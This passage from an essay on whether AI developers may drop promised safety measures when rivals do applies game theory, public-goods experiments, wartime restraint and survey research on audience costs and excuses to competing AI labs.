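Leading developers release new models several times a year, so they normally have many rounds ahead of them. But a developer that expects its next model to win the race outright has little reason to fear retaliation. Morrow (2009) reaches a similar conclusion about armies in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*. In his model, a side that has kept to an agreement is most tempted to break it when it is about to win, because a defeated enemy can't retaliate.

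### One false report

Retaliation also requires each player to know what the other did. Suppose both labs play tit for tat and have kept their filters for years. Then Lab A receives a false report that Lab B has dropped its filters, so Lab A drops its own in the next round. Lab B, which did nothing wrong, retaliates one round later. By then Lab A has restored its filters, because Lab B's last move looked cooperative. Lab A then retaliates against Lab B's breach, and the labs keep taking turns dropping their filters.

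In every round one lab gets 5 points and the other gets 0, so each averages 2.5 instead of 3. *Evolutionary games on graphs*, a review of this research, describes the pattern as a deadlock with no real hope of escape. A second mistake may end the deadlock, but it may also leave both labs without filters at once. If random mistakes keep occurring, however rarely, the labs eventually spend a quarter of their time in each of the table's four boxes, and the average falls to 2.25.

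The public does worse than these scores suggest. While the labs take turns, there is always one unfiltered model on the market.

AI developers could easily misread each other in this way. In August 2026, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training before outsiders knew about it. A rival playing tit for tat might have thought Anthropic was refusing to slow down, and sped up in reply.

Players can reduce the damage by forgiving some breaches. One simple rule is to retaliate only after two breaches in a row, but a rival that knows the rule can breach every other round without being punished. In the example, the rival would average 4 points and the forgiving lab 1.5. A player using generous tit for tat forgives at random, so the rival can't tell which breaches will go unpunished. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) describes this as a way to be generous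 without being easy to exploit.

How often a lab can forgive breaches depends on the payoffs. Lab B gains 2 points from a breach and loses 3 if Lab A retaliates. If Lab A forgives a share g of breaches, Lab B's expected loss is 3 × (1 − g), ignoring the chance that the game ends first. This is at least 2 as long as g is no more than one-third, so Lab A can forgive up to a third of breaches without making them profitable. If both labs forgive a third, each has a two-in-three chance of retaliating when its turn comes. After a false report, an average of only two retaliations then follow before the labs return to cooperation.

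Under contrite tit for tat, a player who breaches by mistake accepts one round of punishment without hitting back, so the dispute ends there. This requires both players to agree on who was at fault. It works if Lab B dropped its filters by accident and knows it, but not if the report that it dropped them was false, because Lab B then has nothing to be contrite about and will treat Lab A's retaliation as an unprovoked breach.

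Whether generosity or contrition works better depends on the other players. In tournaments and simulations with random errors, Wu and Axelrod (1995) found that generosity worked very well against players who had not adapted to errors, while contrition worked better among players who had. A developer that matches every apparent lapse uses neither method, because generosity requires sometimes declining to retaliate and contrition requires admitting a fault.

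### Punishment that misses the offender

Even if Lab A knows exactly what Lab B did, it has the bigger problem that lowering real safeguards may not hurt a rival. Tit for tat works in the example because retaliation hurts the offender. When Lab A drops its filters in reply, Lab B gets 1 point or less, compared with 3 when both labs kept their promises.

Lab A's release without filters takes away some of Lab B's customers, but Lab B still saves the cost of its own filters. Suppose Lab B therefore gets 3.5 points, not 1, when both labs are careless. It gains 2 points by breaching first. After Lab A matches it, Lab B is still half a point better off than if both had kept their promises, so no threat of matching can deter it, however many rounds are left.

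The threat works only if Lab B would rather be in an industry where everybody is careful than in one where nobody is. It might, if it fears a catastrophe, harsher laws or a loss of public trust in AI. But a developer that strongly feared these things probably would not have dropped its filters. Matching has the least effect on developers that care mainly about sales, and they most need deterring.

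It is also hard to tell whether Lab A is punishing anyone. Punishers usually give something up, which shows people that the punishment is serious. Matching the breach saves Lab A money and time, and a lab that only wanted to be rid of its filters would do the same thing.

### When people can only withhold

Economists have studied what happens when people can respond to a cheat only by ceasing to cooperate. In a public-goods game, each group member can keep money or pay it into a shared project that benefits everyone. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked participants how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the others. Half were conditional cooperators, who gave more if the others gave more, and a third were free riders.

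A single free rider can make conditional cooperation collapse, even if nobody means to punish anyone. Suppose a group of four has one member who gives nothing and three conditional cooperators, who each match the average of what the other members gave in the previous round. The three start by giving 12 tokens each. Each sees that the others gave 12, 12 and 0, an average of 8, and gives 8 in the next round. Their contributions then fall to about 5.3 each, and then to 3.6.

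Fehr and Gächter tested whether a more targeted response would prevent the decline in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). They put 112 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round. Each token contributed to the group's project returned 0.4 tokens to every member, including the contributor. If all four contributed everything, each ended the round with 32 tokens. If one contributed nothing while the others contributed everything, the free rider ended with 44 and the others with 24.

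If a loyal member responds by withdrawing all 20 tokens, the free rider loses 8, but so does each of the two other loyal members, and the member who withdraws gains 12. Withdrawal therefore hurts the innocent members as much as the guilty one and rewards the person doing the punishing. Matching a careless AI developer's lapse has much the same faults, except that most of the innocent people it hurts are outside the group of developers.

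In ten of the 20 rounds, Fehr and Gächter let students punish individuals. After seeing what each group member had contributed, students could pay to reduce a particular member's earnings. Three punishment points, for example, cost the punisher 4 tokens and took 30 percent of the target's earnings. A free rider with 44 tokens would lose 13.2, and nobody else in the group except the punisher would lose anything.

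Some students stayed in the same group for all ten rounds of each kind, while others changed groups every round. The table gives the average contribution out of 20 tokens.

| | All ten rounds | Final round |
|---|---|---|
| Changing groups, no punishment | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Changing groups, with punishment | 11.5 | 12.3 |
| Fixed groups, no punishment | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Fixed groups, with punishment | 17.0 | 18.2 |

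In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the students in fixed groups contributed everything they had, while 53 percent of the same students contributed nothing in the last round without it. Contributions rose as soon as punishment became possible and fell as soon as it ended, regardless of which condition the students played first.

Students punished the lowest contributors most heavily. In fixed groups, a student who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average lost about 68 percent of their earnings. Students punished low contributors even in changing groups, where they were very unlikely to meet the offender again and so had nothing to gain from punishing them. A few students who had given more than average also received some punishment.

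Transparency alone does not explain the difference. Students in the rounds without punishment saw only their group's total, but Fehr and Gächter also ran separate sessions without punishment in which students saw every member's contribution, and those students gave no more than the others. If this carries over to AI, publishing each developer's safeguards will not keep standards up unless somebody can penalize careless developers.

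The students played for modest sums in groups of four equals, and their choices affected only their own group. AI developers are unequal, and most of the people they endanger have no say in what they do. Both differences are reasons to expect withholding to work even less well among developers than it did among the students.

### When one round may decide everything

Race models drop the assumption that developers will interact again. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published the best-known one, "Racing to the precipice", in 2016. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it as a contest in which several teams compete to build a transformative AI and each decides how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its safety level, between 0 and 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster.

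If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much a team minds losing to another. A team with an enmity of 0 is equally happy whoever wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 finds losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is. The team behind will cut its safety until it would gain nothing by winning at greater risk, and the leader has to cut its own safety far enough to stay ahead. In equilibrium, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. At an enmity of 0.3 or less, the leader can be completely safe and still stay ahead.

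A less careful rival pushes the leader to be less careful too. But the leader isn't punishing the rival, and its lower safety does nothing to restore the rival's. There is no later round in which either could benefit from a reputation for retaliating.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, extra information can increase the danger. A team that knows how far behind it is can work out how much safety it must give up to win, and the leader can work out how much it must give up in response.

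Newer work suggests that secrecy has its own dangers. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing a risk of disaster. They can keep racing forever only if the risk is low, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. This is compatible with the earlier result, since information about a rival in a single race mainly helps a team decide how much safety to give up. Firms that compete repeatedly also need that information to check whether their rival is still holding back.

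Researchers disagree about whether the fear of a shared catastrophe would stop a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that it wouldn't, no matter how large the catastrophe. Each player faces the same danger if the other gets there first, so the danger doesn't affect the decision to move early. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The answer depends largely on whether a player can reduce its own danger by holding back. It can if its rival would hold back too, but not if the rival would cause the same catastrophe a month later.

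*To regulate or not* (2019) models a different risk, in which developers who ignore safety move faster and save money but may suffer a setback themselves. A careless developer can therefore lose its gains even if no one retaliates. This may describe a company whose unsafe product drives away its customers, but not one whose model helps a stranger make a weapon.

Punishing a rival could also backfire. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which falling behind made players develop less safely. If real companies react the same way, a penalty that sets Lab B back could make it more careless, unless the penalty also requires Lab B to restore its filters before it can catch up.

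All of these models depend on how much the winner gains and how much safety slows a team down, and nobody has measured either well for AI. They are more useful for identifying what would make matching a rival's breach dangerous than for predicting what a particular company will do.

### Gas, submarines and bombs

States at war have faced the same choice. Before the Second World War, governments tried to prevent submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and the use of poison gas. The limit on gas largely held on Europe's battlefields, but the other two collapsed.

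The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons in war. Many states, including Britain and France, reserved the right to reply in kind when they joined. This in effect made the ban a promise not to use gas first. Such conditions were normal at the time. *Reciprocity and the Law of War* (2009) traces the law of war to rules that bound a state only towards enemies that accepted and observed them. But according to Peeler's *The Persistence of Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, states removed explicit rights of reprisal from the Geneva Conventions after the war.

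The reservations resemble the competitor clauses in AI safety frameworks but differ in two ways. They let a state reply with gas only after an enemy had used it, whereas OpenAI's clause can apply once a rival develops a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. A reply with gas would also have fallen on the enemy, so the threat was better targeted than a threat to release an unfiltered model.

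The limit on gas survived several incidents that could have ended it. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, describes how Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge in 1939 and killed several Germans. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and stopped their own foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 they received five reports of Soviet gas attacks and had twelve soldiers with mustard gas wounds, but decided the evidence was too weak.

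In December 1943, a German bomb hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas spread through the harbour and over the town, and many people died. The Allies at first covered up the accident, but later prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did so first. During the battle at Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot. The Allied commander quickly told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German officer believed him.

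At sea, one mistake helped end a limit on submarine warfare. Britain and Germany had agreed that submarines would not sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler had ordered his submarines to obey the rule because he hoped to avoid a wider war. But on September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German submarine sank the British liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people. Britain called the attack deliberate and introduced countermeasures, some of which broke the spirit of the agreement. German submariners then cited these countermeasures when they asked for permission to attack freely. By October Germany had largely dropped the limit against British ships, and Britain dropped it against German ships the following spring.

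Britain and Germany agreed at the start of World War II not to bomb undefended civilians. In May 1940 British aircraft attacked Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident at first, and Germany did not retaliate. On August 24, twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The reprisals that followed ended any hope of restraint.

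### Why states answered some breaches and ignored others

Legro argues that a breach led to escalation when the armed forces already wanted to use the weapon. Germany's submarine service had trained to attack merchant shipping. Britain's navy saw little value in such attacks, and in December 1939 a British submarine surfaced to stop and search a German liner that it could have torpedoed. Britain's air force had believed since the First World War that bombing could break an enemy's morale, while Germany's air force mainly supported the army.

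Neither the German nor the British army liked gas. German commanders relied on fast advances, which gas would have slowed, and the British army distrusted technical weapons and the civilian chemists who came with them. Both armies therefore had reason to accept innocent explanations for enemy gas.

On this account, retaliation was partly a pretext. Churchill had asked about bombing Berlin in July 1940, a month before the raid on London, and had given September 1 as a planning date. The raid was also so small that there was good reason to suspect it was an accident. Legro acknowledges that historians still dispute Churchill's motives, but the evidence suggests that Britain was at least ready to escalate before Germany bombed London.

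Morrow gives more weight to reciprocity. He collected data on nine areas of the laws of war, covering wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion to the 1991 Gulf War, and graded each side's compliance on a four-level scale. In more than 90 percent of cases, the two sides were no more than one level apart. Their compliance matched more closely when both had ratified the relevant treaty, and he estimates that reciprocal responses were 28 to 162 percent stronger in those cases than in others.

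Compliance also depended on who could commit a violation. It was best for chemical and biological weapons, which soldiers can't use unless their commanders supply them, so a gas attack usually reflects official policy. Compliance was worst for the treatment of civilians, whom any armed soldier can harm. An enemy can't easily tell whether such crimes are policy or indiscipline, so retaliation often punishes a government for something it didn't order, and may set off a feud. Civilians also have little power to retaliate.

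Morrow's data consist of grades for each side's conduct over a whole war, so they can't show which side was responding to the other. They also can't show whether two sides that both behaved well did so because of deterrence or self-restraint. The two sides had the same grade in just over half of cases, but Morrow finds that responses generally didn't match the violations that triggered them. He concludes that reciprocity in war is not a tit-for-tat process.

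One episode helps separate the two explanations. In 1942 Britain had strong evidence that Japan was using gas in China but chose to ignore it, partly for fear that Japan might retaliate with gas against India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, but the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence. Legro's theory explains this later refusal better, because the dislike of gas remained after the fear had gone.

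Morrow's theory better explains why gas was a manageable problem to begin with. But the reports from Poland, Russia and Italy show that even gas caused much confusion, which the armies involved chose to interpret generously. Legro finds that military culture fits all seven outcomes he compares. But he picked those cases from two countries in a single war, and it is easier to identify a culture that favours restraint when one already knows that restraint lasted.

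These cases apply to AI only by analogy. Releasing a model without its promised filters is a little like using gas in war, since senior managers normally have to approve it and outsiders can often detect it. Weak monitoring of AI agents inside a company is more like mistreating prisoners, since it happens out of sight. A rival can't easily tell whether the weak monitoring is policy or a mistake, so a rule of replying in kind would be especially dangerous there.

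Legro's work also gives a reason to check what a developer wanted before its rival lapsed. Churchill had a planning date for bombing Berlin before any bombs fell on London. If Lab A had drafted a policy without filters before Lab B's release, it could hardly claim that the policy was a punishment for that release.

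## Does the public forgive a promise broken because the other side broke it first?

Even if retaliation fails to discipline a rival, the public may approve of it. If people think that Lab B's breach entitles Lab A to break its own promise, Lab A loses little support by doing so. Political scientists have run many survey experiments on broken commitments, and some vary what the other side did or what excuse the offender gave. People generally judge a breach more leniently if a rival broke its commitment first, but most of those who would have objected still do. The participants were judging governments, parties and armies, so applying the results to AI companies is an extrapolation.

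### Two kinds of leniency

The license effect can include a softer view of the action itself as well as forgiveness for the broken promise. The forgiveness alone is the strict license effect, which is the difference between two audience costs:

strict license effect = (audience cost if Lab B kept its promise) − (audience cost if Lab B broke its promise first)

Suppose Lab A releases a model without the outside safety tests it had promised, and pollsters in two countries ask people whether they disapprove. The results below are invented.

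| | Lab B kept its promise | Lab B broke its promise first |
|---|---|---|
| Country X: Lab A had promised tests | 70% | 50% |
| Country X: Lab A had promised nothing | 45% | 40% |
| Country Y: Lab A had promised tests | 70% | 50% |
| Country Y: Lab A had promised nothing | 45% | 25% |

In both countries, Lab B's breach reduces disapproval of Lab A's breach by 20 points. In Country X, Lab A's audience cost falls from 25 points (70 minus 45) to 10 (50 minus 40), so the strict license effect is 15 points. In Country Y, the audience cost is 25 points either way, so the strict license effect is zero. Disapproval falls there because people see less harm in an untested model once Lab B has released one, not because they forgive the broken promise.

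The difference between the two countries matters to anyone who relies on Lab A's word. In Country Y, the promise gives Lab A as much reason to run the tests as it did before Lab B's breach, while in Country X it now gives less than half as much.

The strict license effect is also harder to measure. If a survey puts 500 people in each of the four groups and about half of them disapprove, the margin of error is about 6 points for the difference between two groups and about 9 points for the strict effect. The survey would need about 3,100 people in total to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true strict effect of 10 points, and about 12,500 for one of 5 points.

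### What people punish

In Fearon's theory, audience costs make a leader's words believable. A leader who will lose support by backing down from a threat has a reason not to bluff, so other governments can take the threat seriously. A safety commitment could work the same way. If Lab A would lose a lot of public support by breaking its commitment, rivals and regulators have some reason to believe it. A large strict license effect would remove that reason just when a careless rival made the commitment hard to keep.

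Tomz tested the theory by comparing opinions of two imaginary presidents. One threatened to stop an invasion and then stayed out, while the other stayed out from the start. Since neither intervened, any extra disapproval of the first president had to come from the empty threat.

A safety commitment is usually a promise to hold back, not a threat to act. *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that if people value consistency, they should punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then enters it, as well as one who threatens to enter and then stays out. The first case is closer to that of a developer that promises to pause and then carries on.

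But people may not dislike the inconsistency itself. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger pointed out in 2016 that a president who makes an empty threat may lose support for having made the threat at all. In an experiment, they separated disapproval of the threat from disapproval of backing down, and concluded that earlier studies may have overestimated how much people care about inconsistency. Similarly, a customer who always thought Lab A's filters were excessive may think less of the company for promising them rather than for dropping them.

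Some people punish inconsistency even when they don't object to the change itself. Oliver Habryka and Zvi Mowshowitz objected to Anthropic's broken promise in 2026 but not to its decision to drop the old policy. Both had followed the policy closely for years, so they are a poor guide to what most people would think.

In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard doubted that audience costs mattered much in real crises. They argued that leaders usually avoid making threats too clear to back out of, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. AI developers also leave themselves room to back out. When critics accused OpenAI of violating its framework with GPT-5.3-Codex, the company could reply that the wording was ambiguous.

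In Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 experiment on trade, people with strong opinions about trade policy reacted little to the news that a policy broke an international agreement, while people without strong opinions reacted more. If the same is true of AI, a broken safety promise will hurt a company most among people who have not already decided how cautious it should be.

Citizens also often forgive a leader for breaking a commitment if they see this as a prudent response to changed circumstances, according to research by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz cited in Morse and Pratt's *Strategies of Contestation* (2022). A rival's lapse could be such a change, but so could the discovery that a safety test doesn't work. If a company cites both, as Anthropic did, and is forgiven, it cannot tell which excuse people accepted.

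### When the other side went first

The closest test of the license effect among these studies is about party politics. Lupu, Rau and Zechmeister (2025), in *Public Tolerance for Anti-Democratic Behavior*, surveyed 1,500 American adults in July 2023 about politicians who bend or break democratic norms. One scenario was gerrymandering, in which the governing party redraws electoral districts to win more seats. About half the participants read only this scenario, while the rest also read that the other party had done the same in a previous term.

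The scenarios named no real party or politician, because mentioning Democrats or Republicans might have reminded people of old grievances. The table shows how many participants called each action somewhat or very justified.

| Action | What the other party had done | Justified, if the text did not mention this | Justified, if it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redraws districts to win seats | The same | 24% | 37% |
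| Adds loyal judges to the courts | The same | 31% | 38% |
| Ignores court rulings | Packed the courts with loyalists | 24% | 32% |

The rival's breach made a clear but limited difference, and most people still thought the second offender was wrong. In the gerrymandering scenario, 76 percent of people did not call the action justified when they knew nothing about the other party. Learning of the rival's breach changed the answer of 13 in every 100 people, or about one in six of those 76. In each of the two court scenarios, it persuaded about one in ten.

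In another scenario, a governor banned rallies by extremists on the other side after an opponent had done the same. The earlier ban raised the share of people who thought the later one justified by only 4 to 4.5 percentage points. People apparently find some breaches easier to excuse than others. Gerrymandering mainly hurts the other party's chances of winning seats, whereas a ban on rallies takes away citizens' right to assemble. Lupu and colleagues did not test whether this difference explains the results, but if it does, people may be less forgiving of a developer whose retaliation endangers the public.

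Participants also rated how democratic each action was, and those ratings rose less than the ratings of whether it was justified. The share who called gerrymandering democratic rose 7 points, from 29 percent when they read nothing about the other party to 36 percent when they knew it had done the same first. The share who called it justified rose 13 points. So some people seem to have thought the governing party was entitled to retaliate even though the act was undemocratic. People might likewise tell a pollster that Lab A's decision was understandable without agreeing that it was safe.

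Party loyalty did not explain the results. In the scenario about adding judges, Independents became 13 points more likely to call the action justified, while Democrats and Republicans did not change significantly. Independents had started out stricter, and the excuse brought them closer to everyone else. Most people have no particular loyalty to Lab A or Lab B, so they are more like Independents and would be stricter at first but more readily accept the excuse.

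Lupu and colleagues suggest that people may accept retaliation as punishment, as a way to restore balance or as a deterrent. They could not tell which reason mattered most. All three fit gerrymandering better than AI, because a party that gerrymanders in return takes seats back from the party that took them, while Lab A's retaliation mostly endangers the public. Voters used to thinking about parties may not notice this difference unless someone points it out.

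The excuse was also no more popular than an appeal to results in surveys in 15 Latin American countries. When the researchers asked whether politicians could act "at the margin of the law" if the other side did so, between 28 percent (in Colombia) and 60 percent (in El Salvador) of people said yes. In 14 of the 15 countries, about as many people would accept the same conduct from politicians who needed it to keep their promises. Lab A might therefore win as much sympathy by saying that its model will help cancer patients as by complaining about Lab B.

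Online experiments with 1,016 people in Colombia and 1,002 in Peru gave weaker results than the American one. In Colombia, a rival's earlier breach made court packing seem more justified, but in Peru the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suggest that Americans may be more used to this kind of argument because their two parties constantly blame each other. The AI industry has several leading companies, so it is less clear who counts as the other side.

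None of these experiments measures the strict license effect. The politicians in the scenarios had broken a norm, but participants were not told that these politicians had personally promised to respect it. The experiments also did not compare them with politicians who were free to act as they liked. The results therefore correspond to only one row of the table for Country X or Country Y, and the other row is needed to tell which country they match.

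### Promises that people treat as conditional

Research on the laws of war comes a little closer to filling this gap. In *A Clash of Norms?*, Chu (2019) found that Americans' views on the treatment of prisoners of war depended on how the enemy behaved, most strongly among people who believed that the United States was legally committed to treating prisoners humanely. International humanitarian law forbids states to abuse prisoners in retaliation, so one might expect people who know the law to oppose abuse whatever the enemy does.

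The enemy's conduct mattered more to people who thought there was a promise, which is consistent with a positive strict license effect. It does not prove the effect, because Chu compared people who already held different beliefs about the law. Those who thought the United States was bound may also have differed in other ways, such as how much they knew about the enemy's obligations.

Given this result, people may read a condition into a unilateral commitment that has none. If a developer promises to keep its filters whatever its competitors do, the public may still understand the promise to hold only as long as competitors keep theirs. Adding a clause that makes the promise depend on competitors would then change the developer's formal duties more than public opinion, because many people would have assumed something like it anyway.

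The comparison is limited because states make these agreements with each other, while Lab A made its promise to the public. Someone can think the enemy has forfeited its claim to decent treatment without thinking that Lab B's actions forfeited the public's claim to safe models.

Chu also explains why some earlier studies found no such effect. They compared people who read that the enemy had behaved badly with people who read nothing about the enemy, and the second group may have assumed it was behaving badly too. The American experiment on gerrymandering could have the same problem, because half the participants read nothing about the other party. Some of them probably assumed that both parties gerrymander. If so, a comparison with a party that had clearly kept to the rules might have shown a larger license effect.

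If people already assume that every AI company cuts corners, news that Lab B broke its promise would likewise hardly change their view of Lab A. But their view might change a great deal if they learned that Lab B had kept its promise at some sacrifice, because Lab A could no longer claim that everyone cuts corners.

Chilton's survey experiment in *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* found more qualified support for reciprocity, the idea that democracies may obey the laws of war when they expect the other side to do so. A scenario in Chilton's *Using Experiments to Study the Influence of International Law* shows why people's motives are hard to separate. American aircraft bomb rebels who are attacking an ally's capital. The rebels then take shelter in civilians' homes, and the pilots can no longer tell them from civilians. Someone who supports more bombing may want to punish the rebels for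 hiding among civilians, or may see no other way to save the capital.

A breach can also make people less cooperative towards others who had no part in it. *Public responses to foreign protectionism* (2023) reports three survey experiments in China on US trade barriers. Learning about the barriers made Chinese citizens less supportive of trade, and parallel experiments found the same for cooperation on technology. A survey experiment in Argentina also supported the result. Some of the reaction was direct reciprocity, a wish to retaliate against the United States in particular, but people also became less willing to trade with countries that had raised no barriers.

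If AI companies' promises work like trade, Lab B's breach may weaken support for safety commitments in general. People might stop caring whether Lab A, or even a third company, keeps its word. Their leniency would come from lost interest in the norm, whereas in the gerrymandering experiment it came from one side's grievance against the other.

Of these studies, Michael Horowitz's 2016 experiments on autonomous weapons are the closest in subject to AI. Many Americans opposed such weapons in the abstract, but they became significantly more supportive of developing them when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Fear of falling behind was enough to raise support, even without a belief that anyone had broken a promise.

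That resembles the argument from competition, and it probably applies best when the careless rival is foreign. Google cited rivalry between countries when it dropped its weapons pledge in 2025. Americans may find this more persuasive than a complaint that another California company has released a model without its safety report. But Horowitz measured support for building a weapon, not whether people would forgive a government that built one after promising not to.

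### Which excuses work

A company that breaks a promise does not have to blame its rival. Morse and Pratt compared several other responses in May 2020, in a survey of 2,529 people in the United States. Participants read that a future American government had violated a treaty on torture, trade or chemical weapons, and that an expert body had confirmed the violation. In some versions the government gave no response. In others it gave one of these:

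- It apologised, or promised to follow the rules more closely.
- It blamed a junior official and announced that it had fired them.
- It attacked the treaty system, either by arguing that American interests came first or by denying that the expert body had any right to judge the United States.

All three kinds of response won the government more support than silence, but none did as well as a version in which the experts later found that the government had complied. Morse and Pratt note that this last result may partly reflect sympathy for an unfairly accused government.

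The responses repaired different parts of the government's reputation. After an apology or a renewed promise, the share of people who thought the government was likely to violate international law again fell from more than 60 percent to 45 percent. After an attack on the treaty system, people were more convinced that the government looked after its own citizens, by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, but less confident that it would obey the law in future.

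An appeal to competition is most like the argument that national interests come first. If the results carry over, a company that says it had to keep up with its rivals may please investors and customers who want it to succeed, while convincing everyone else that it will do the same thing again. An admission of fault would do more to rebuild trust in the company's next promise. Silence, xAI's official response when it published its Grok 4 card late, would be the worst choice.

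Critics can answer some excuses more easily than others. In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Morse and Pratt (2025) asked Americans whether they wanted to punish foreign governments accused of military aggression or human rights abuses. People became less willing to punish a government that denied the accusation or claimed extenuating circumstances. Challenging the legitimacy of the law itself had no significant effect. A separate experiment with foreign policy professionals around the world gave similar results.

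A government's denial stopped working once an international organisation rebutted it, but a claim of extenuating circumstances kept some of its effect even after a rebuttal. This makes sense, because evidence can more easily show that a government did something than that its reasons were inadequate.

A rival's lapse is usually an excuse of the second kind. If Lab A falsely denies that it removed its filters, an outside evaluator can test the model and say so. If Lab A admits it but argues that Lab B left it no choice, the evaluator has to discuss market share, Lab B's safeguards and what would have happened otherwise, and many people will stop listening before the explanation is over. The professionals reacted similarly, which also suggests that expertise alone does not protect people from such arguments. This gives regulators a reason to decide in advance which excuses they will accept.

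### Turning the charge on the critic

When a rival complains, a company can also try to discredit it by pointing to the rival's own lapse. Governments commonly use this tactic, often called whataboutism, against each other. In August and September 2021, political scientists tested it on 2,452 American adults. Participants read about an imaginary crisis in 2027 in which Russia, Turkey or Germany had either secretly funded a candidate in a French election or mistreated refugees. In the scenario, the US government criticised the country and threatened to punish it.

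In some versions the accused country made no comment. In others it replied that the United States had done wrong itself, and independent fact-checkers confirmed this. The table shows how much each reply reduced support for the American position, compared with no comment.

| The US misdeed that the country cited | Drop in approval of US conduct | Drop in support for sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Similar and recent | 18 points | 10 points |
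| Similar but decades old | 13 points | 9 points |
| Unrelated | 7 points | No significant drop |

Americans were about as receptive to this reply from an adversary, Russia, as from an ally, Germany. They were more receptive when the two misdeeds were alike. This suggests that if a rival complains about an AI company's late safety report, the company can answer fairly well by pointing to the rival's own late report, but that this would be a poor answer to a complaint about stolen model weights.

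The tactic worked mainly by discrediting the critic. The researchers estimated that almost 32 percent of the fall in approval came from people losing faith in the sincerity of the American criticism, and only about 5 percent from a feeling that the two countries were morally equivalent. So people were mostly deciding that the United States was in no position to complain, rather than excusing the foreign government.

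This is a weaker form of license than the one in the gerrymandering experiment. If xAI had cited GPT-4.1 when an OpenAI researcher criticised the release of Grok 4, the reply would probably have hurt OpenAI's credibility. It would have been much less effective against a nonprofit or regulator with no similar lapse, and it would not have shown that xAI was right to skip the report.

A critic with a bad record can recover some of its authority by admitting its failures. In January 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 3,200 Americans and let the US government answer the charge. In the refugee scenario, the government reduced the damage by 11 points when it said it had investigated its own failures and made improvements, and by 8 points when it pointed to its wider record of helping refugees. In the election scenario, no reply significantly changed approval. A developer that wants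 to hold its rivals to a standard would therefore do well to fix its own lapses first, though this may not be enough.

### Would people judge an AI company in the same way?

In all these experiments, researchers told the participants about the breach. In real life, most people have never heard of a capability threshold, and few could say which companies promised to publish system cards. People can't punish a developer for breaking a promise if they don't know it made one.

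The same problem exists in international politics. *Audience, agenda setting, and issue salience in international negotiations* defines the audience as the people and groups that follow an issue and can punish the government. When an issue gets little attention, the audience is only interest groups and the attentive public. As it gets more attention, ordinary voters join, and they tend to know less about the issue and care more about national honour.

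The audience for a typical change to a safety framework is probably a few journalists, researchers, campaigners, policy staff and employees. They are more likely than the general public to know what the old text said, whether the rival's lapse was similar and whether the company had already planned the change. A false excuse should therefore be less effective. The penalty for breaking a promise should also depend more on a small number of people, some of whom work for the companies or compete with them.

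A serious accident would change this quickly. If Lab A's unfiltered model helped someone attack a city's water supply, millions of people would learn about the broken promise and the excuse on the same day. The survey experiments are a better guide to that situation than to a quiet edit of a policy document. But the experiments measure reactions to a breach that has not hurt anyone the respondents know, and few people who had just lost their water supply would care that Lab B dropped its filters first.

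Companies also lack some of the loyalty that helps governments. Some Americans support their government when it breaks a treaty because they think it is protecting them, but an AI company has no citizens to support it for that reason. Still, people can care about the conduct of groups to which they have no ties. In surveys in France, Britain and the United States, average approval of foreign armies and rebel groups was roughly 0.35 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to between 0.55 and 0.60 when participants learned that the group had complied with the laws of war. A developer that keeps its promise while a rival breaks its own might earn similar credit, if people hear about it.

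Ordinary opinion polls can't show how large the license effect is for AI companies. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is moving too fast may still think it unfair to expect one company to slow down alone. Someone who distrusts all AI companies may have expected Lab A to break its promise whatever Lab B did, and so may think no worse of it. Even when a pollster asks directly whether American companies should slow down if others don't, the answer reflects several opinions, including how dangerous AI is, how much a lead over China matters and whether a promise should bind a company regardless of what others do. To separate these opinions, a pollster would have to give randomly chosen groups different accounts of what Lab A had promised and what Lab B had done.

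Such a survey should also include a rival that has not yet acted, since Anthropic's 2026 rewrite relied on a forecast. In the experiments on gerrymandering and court packing, the other party had already acted. People who excuse a company because its rival acted first may not excuse it because the rival was going to act, which any company can claim at any time. People might also be more forgiving of a company that announces the change openly than of one that waits until it has a dangerous model to sell.

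The number of rivals that break their promises may also matter. The political experiments had only one opponent, so when that opponent broke the rules, nobody was left who had kept them. If Lab B breaks its promise while three other developers visibly keep theirs, critics can cite those three when Lab A says that keeping its own promise is impossible. Lab A's excuse could then fail, even if the same excuse works between two parties.

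## How have employees and customers of AI companies responded?

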